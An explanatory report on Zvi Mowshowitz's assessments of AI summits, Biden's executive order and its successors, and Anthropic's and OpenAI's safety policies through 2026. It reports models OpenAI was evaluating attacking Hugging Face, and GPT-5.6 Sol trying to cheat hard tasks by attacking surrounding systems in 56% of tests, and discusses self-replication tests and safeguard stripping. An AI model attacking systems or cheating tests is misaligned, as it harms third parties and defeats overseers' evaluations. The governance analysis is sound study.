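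Mowshowitz called the summit a success because two more were promised, in South Korea and France. Britain and the United States were also setting up AI safety institutes to test models, Bengio would lead an international report on the science, and the leading companies had shared their safety policies.

Mowshowitz thought the main thing missing from the summit was existential risk. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had spoken about it plainly beforehand, and Mowshowitz was deeply disappointed that Sunak left it out of his closing speech, presumably to preserve the consensus. Kanjun Qiu, who runs an AI company and attended, also reported almost no discussion of agents and suggested that this was because they still worked poorly. Mowshowitz considered this a serious gap, because governments were planning to rely on capability evaluations and he could not imagine AI continuing to advance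 without agents becoming ubiquitous. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026, by models that OpenAI was evaluating at the time, suggests he was right.

He also saw little concrete policy. The summit had raised awareness, but he noted that "raising awareness" is often code for not doing anything. He ended by saying he would not be surprised if, in five years, people saw the summit either as a watershed or as a day when nothing important happened.

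### From Bletchley to Paris

Governments met again in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. By then Trump was president again, and the French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a turn from caution to boosterism. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. According to *Nobody wants to talk about AI safety*, sixty countries, including China, signed the closing declaration, but Britain and the United States refused. Britain objected that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

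In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* (2025), Mowshowitz wrote that the dream of Bletchley "seems to be dead". A researcher he quotes said the organisers had moved discussion of Bengio's report, one of Bletchley's main products, to a hotel room away from the venue. He thought the summits' most concrete legacy was likely to be the companies' written safety policies. In 2023 he had put a lot of weight on the promise of further meetings, but that promise turned out to be weak evidence of what governments would say at them. The institutes lasted better, and both Britain's and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still test frontier models.

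### What was built on the order

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months, which was too short a time to find out whether companies would hide behind it. After the Paris summit, Mowshowitz complained that without the order the United States lacked even basic transparency about frontier models. He also thought events had vindicated those who wanted to pass regulation "before the window closes".

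The order's main threshold survived in state law. California state senator Scott Wiener used it in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, which the governor signed in 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Other limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
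| SB 53 (California) | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Some duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Signed in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 in the original version | Amended in March 2026 to follow California more closely | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Wiener almost certainly took the threshold from Biden's order. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on SB 53, both give it as "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same number and wording as in the order. For New York, AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* gives the original threshold, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains how closely the final law follows California's. Microsoft also adopted 10^26 as a trigger for its safety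 policy.

The state laws that built on Biden's order are also relevant to Ng's fear, because they still mostly require disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that Wiener dropped the direct mandates of his earlier bill and relied on transparency and reporting. The revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties even if 10^26 operations become cheap.

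The order had much less lasting effect in Washington. Trump's first AI order of 2025 aimed to remove barriers to development, and in December he signed another to counter state AI laws. On 2 June 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. He had pulled an earlier version in May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against China. That draft allowed up to 90 days of access, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

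The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks resemble Biden's. But officials now decide which models count by testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in a classified process, rather than by a published amount of training compute. Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House, bet that officials had classified the process to hide their failure to agree on anything better than 10^26 operations.

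The testing scheme in Trump's order is officially voluntary, but in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* (2026) Mowshowitz called it a licensing requirement in all but name. He disliked the secrecy, the large role for spy agencies and the exclusive focus on cyberattacks, but he preferred the order to nothing. He saw SB 1047 and the frontier-model parts of Biden's order as a lost chance to regulate in a way that would have been harder for a government to abuse.

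Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Biden's order had given officials no power to block a model. The critics of 2023 were therefore right that federal control would become much heavier. But Trump imposed that control after Anthropic's Mythos model showed a large jump in cyber ability, and it did not grow out of Biden's reporting requirements, which Trump had abolished.

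Mowshowitz wanted Congress to turn the foundation into law. By 4 December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI but passed none of them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

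## How did Mowshowitz judge the AI companies' safety policies?

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies under nine headings, which ranged from security to the labelling of AI-generated material. Mowshowitz ranked Anthropic's answers first and OpenAI's a clear second, although someone he trusted rated the two equally.

Mowshowitz liked Google DeepMind's promise to watch for unexpectedly strong performance during training, but the company wrote almost entirely about misuse and committed to very little. Microsoft seemed to leave safety to OpenAI, and he called Amazon's answer "generic corporate speak". He found no content in the answer from Inflection, a chatbot start-up. He considered Meta among the worst because it gives away its models' parameters and would not promise to stop if a model became dangerous enough. He pointed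 out that people could strip the safeguards from such a model in about two hours.

Mowshowitz would not call any of these "responsible scaling policies" (RSPs), because scaling means training more powerful models and no company had given convincing conditions under which it would refuse to train one. At best, Anthropic had a policy for releasing a model that was already safe to build and test, so he suggested "responsible deployment policy" instead. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the term "responsible scaling policy" presupposes that a company can scale responsibly and should keep scaling by default. Mowshowitz shared this concern. He also agreed with Habryka that ARC Evals should change its definition of an RSP, from the capabilities a developer "is prepared to handle safely" to those it claims it can handle.

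### How Anthropic's alarm worked

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its existing models were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could give practical help with catastrophic weapons or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it lacked the safeguards for the next level.

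To get enough warning, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute rose fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so tripling both the compute and the algorithms' efficiency counts as a ninefold rise. Anthropic also set the warning threshold low enough to leave a sixfold buffer of effective compute before the real danger.

If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, Anthropic would design its tests to trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger them, but Anthropic would have to test again by 396. The model would trigger the tests then, while still a third below the danger level. Without this buffer, the tests would trigger only at 600, and a model tested at 599 could grow to almost 2,400 units before the next test.

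Anthropic designed the autonomy test to be easy to trigger. It gave the model ten tries at each task and counted one success as a pass, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved quickly. Passing half the tasks triggered the test. With 20 tasks, a model could do this with 10 successes in 200 tries, if each success was on a different task. A model with a 7% chance of success on each try would pass a given task about half the time, since 1 − 0.93^10 is roughly 0.52.

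If the test gave a warning and the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious, and would then write a new one. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down the model's parameters, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

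### What he thought was missing

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic "major kudos". He thought the company had made real commitments that required sacrifice, above all its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. He also liked that Anthropic would judge a model by its underlying abilities, since anyone who stole the model could remove its trained refusals.

Mowshowitz complained mainly that Anthropic had left ASL-4 undefined. The company promised a definition by the time it reached ASL-3 and offered some early guesses at what would qualify, such as a model that could survive in the real world indefinitely or greatly speed up AI research. Mowshowitz wanted at least a list of warning signs immediately, because he thought the step from ASL-3 to ASL-4 might be short.

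Mowshowitz also wanted Anthropic to quantify its claims. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world, and he asked how unlikely. He wanted at least 99% confidence in each such claim, preferably 99.9%. He said he was judging the policy as if he did not trust the company, because other companies might copy it and people under great pressure would have to apply it.

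The sixfold buffer works only if abilities grow smoothly, an assumption Mowshowitz did not trust. If a model suddenly gained a dangerous skill between 99 and 396 units, the warning would come too late. If the buffer failed, Anthropic planned to test more often, perhaps with a larger buffer. Mowshowitz thought this response was too mild, because such a failure would show that the company's whole understanding of the risk was wrong. He argued that Anthropic should then treat every later model as one level more dangerous than its tests indicated, and ideally stop scaling until it knew what had happened.

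Mowshowitz's deepest objection was that Anthropic treated training itself as safe. Anthropic planned for theft of a model and misuse by customers. Mowshowitz thought that at ASL-3 even running the tests could become dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face later showed. At ASL-4, he would begin to worry about training.

Habryka added that Anthropic's promise to pause had little force because the company would pause only while it lacked certain security measures, which it was confident it could put in place. No test result would stop it from training a model altogether.

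### The dispute over RSPs

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of RSPs, defended Anthropic's policy. He praised its concrete test results and put the probability that the alarm would sound before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". He agreed that the tests were rough and that Anthropic needed independent oversight. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause would reduce risk further but would be politically difficult and costly, and that good RSPs could deliver most of the benefit while making regulation more likely.

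Mowshowitz agreed that the crux was how responsible scaling policies (RSPs) would affect government regulation. He would support even flawed RSPs if they made good regulation easier, but thought they could do more harm than good if governments treated them as a substitute for it. He complained that some RSP supporters were portraying advocates of a pause as extreme, which made substitution more likely. He also disliked Holden Karnofsky's phrase for RSPs, "robustly good compromise", and quoted a LessWrong user who replied that if someone wants to kill you, you don't negotiate over how many limbs they may take.

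Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, addressed this worry at the summit. He said RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it", and that governments could turn the best parts into testing and auditing rules. Mowshowitz called the statement a huge step in the right direction, and said it would answer much of the criticism if Anthropic repeated it consistently.

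Christiano was right that the policies would help advance regulation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, the policies served as a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the EU's AI Act. But Karnofsky had warned that governments might write existing RSPs into law and stop there, and the state laws do mostly require companies to publish and follow policies they design themselves.

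### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made no specific commitments in its submission for the summit. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 was much more concrete, and Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that it exceeded his expectations and that he also preferred the name.

OpenAI would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. The model's overall rating would be its worst category rating. OpenAI would test each time effective compute doubled. After adding safeguards, it could release a model rated Medium or below and continue developing one rated High or below.

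OpenAI published only an example scorecard, so Mowshowitz himself rated GPT-4 Turbo, then the latest version of GPT-4. On a scale where 1 is Low and 4 is Critical, he gave it 2.1 for cyberattacks, about 1.7 for weapons, 1.5 for persuasion and 1.8 for autonomy. His highest score was 2.2 for dangers nobody had thought of, a fifth category he wanted OpenAI to add.

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's Critical thresholds were much too high. A model would be Critical for autonomy if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction, escape OpenAI's security, or do AI research entirely by itself. He called each of these a "five-alarm fire". A company that stops only when it reaches Critical has already built a Critical model, so he wanted OpenAI to stop as soon as further training might plausibly produce one.

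For the same reason, he objected to counting safeguards when deciding whether to continue training. If a model can break into any computer, it may do so before anyone adds them. He also doubted that some safeguards would remove the ability they targeted. OpenAI's example scorecard included a model that became less politically persuasive after safeguards. Mowshowitz replied that if a model can persuade people to drink plenty of water, it can probably persuade them to drink Coca-Cola.

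Under the framework, a Preparedness team tested models, a Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Mowshowitz wanted all four to have a veto over risky steps. He compared the plan to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which engineers could advise against but not stop.

| | Anthropic's RSP, September 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 |
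|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Misuse and autonomy | Cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy |
| Scale | AI Safety Levels, with ASL-4 undefined | Low, Medium, High and Critical |
| Tests | Every fourfold rise in effective compute | Every doubling of effective compute |
| Limit on release | Safeguards for the model's level | Medium or below, after safeguards |
| Limit on training | Pause if security for the next level is not ready | High or below, after safeguards |
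| Role of the board | Approves changes to the policy | Can reverse leadership's decisions |

### Version 2.0 and the first Critical model

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, just before it released its o3 model. Mowshowitz reviewed the new version in May, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He first reread his 2023 post and stood by "essentially everything" in it.

Version 2.0 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, stopped tracking persuasion, and moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics. Mowshowitz thought removing persuasion was a serious mistake. OpenAI wanted to cover only harms that were immediate or irreversible, and he answered that people persuaded by an AI might not want to undo the harm.

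OpenAI also made it explicit that it would release models with High abilities if it judged the safeguards sufficient. Mowshowitz called this a large retreat but admitted that little had changed in practice, because OpenAI had always counted safeguards towards the rating. He still found no vetoes. The chief executive, or someone he chose, could decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which Mowshowitz summed up as "Sam Altman's call". He judged the new version "a step backwards" overall.

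OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement worried him most. One test was whether AI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. He calculated that at about four weeks per generation, OpenAI would be at least three generations further on before it knew it had crossed the threshold. A 2026 critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes a similar complaint and adds that no outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5 in this category.

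*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would handle a Critical model. The company promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a model called Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules but allowed other work to continue.

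By then OpenAI had already slowed down because of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models. The company also held back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August and confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra to the public two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

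Mowshowitz warned in 2023 that OpenAI's High and Critical risk levels seemed close together. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, only about six months before it thought Astra might be Critical. He also wrote that a model with such abilities should, at minimum, have no connection to outside networks. OpenAI instead restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to selected users and relied on refusals and monitoring for everyone else. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards.

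OpenAI tested its models on very hard tasks that gave them a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when its safeguards were off, while Astra never did. This gave OpenAI some evidence for its view that better training had made Astra, the more capable model, safer, though Mowshowitz had warned in 2023 against relying on tests that cover only specific, known dangers.

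The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team*, by the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In May, OpenAI (2026) had said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. After the summer's events, OpenAI promised to revise the framework, and in November it set out its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

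### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic loosened its policy in stages. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed sixfold buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number. It also decided that passing the autonomy test would lead to more investigation and faster preparation, instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each new level before reaching it.

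Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to pause whatever its competitors do. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

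Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to delaying development if necessary in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. If competitors are close and careless about safety, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

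Mowshowitz responded on 1 April in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on. The company had always reserved the right to change the policy, but some of its employees had described it as binding. In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear, and that anyone who missed them could not have read the document. Habryka said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company.

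Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, argued for the change. He thought companies do not know enough to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic had chosen some badly. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable, but thought people should still hold Anthropic responsible for having made the promise. Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Habryka. He did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would, and he thanked it for admitting the change before a crisis. But he concluded that "the experiment is over" and thought the change had made future trust between companies and governments harder.

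Mowshowitz gave the experiment some credit because Anthropic had built the ASL-3 safeguards and its example had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own policies. He also promised that if Anthropic ever paused for a long time and seriously hurt itself by doing so, he would say publicly that he had been wrong.

### Which of his requests the companies met

| Request in 2023 | Outcome | What happened |
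|---|---|---|
| Clearer thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, from OpenAI | Met | Mowshowitz accepted the 2025 definitions |
| A clear statement from Anthropic that voluntary policies are not enough | Met | Anthropic now says outside bodies should decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate |
| An early definition of ASL-4 | Partly met | Anthropic added higher thresholds in 2025, but stopped defining future safety levels in 2026 |
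| Risks stated as probabilities, from Anthropic | Not met | Anthropic calls for a "strong argument" and sets no maximum probability |
| Outside oversight when Anthropic weakens its policy | Not met | The board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Better measurement of persuasion, from OpenAI | Refused | OpenAI dropped the category |
| A halt before a model becomes Critical | Refused | OpenAI continued some work on Astra and released it with safeguards |
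| A veto for each of four bodies at OpenAI | Refused | Leadership still makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it |

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in opening its decisions to scrutiny. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and the trust can demand an outside review. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report, so each has a veto in the case where Anthropic no longer promises to pause.
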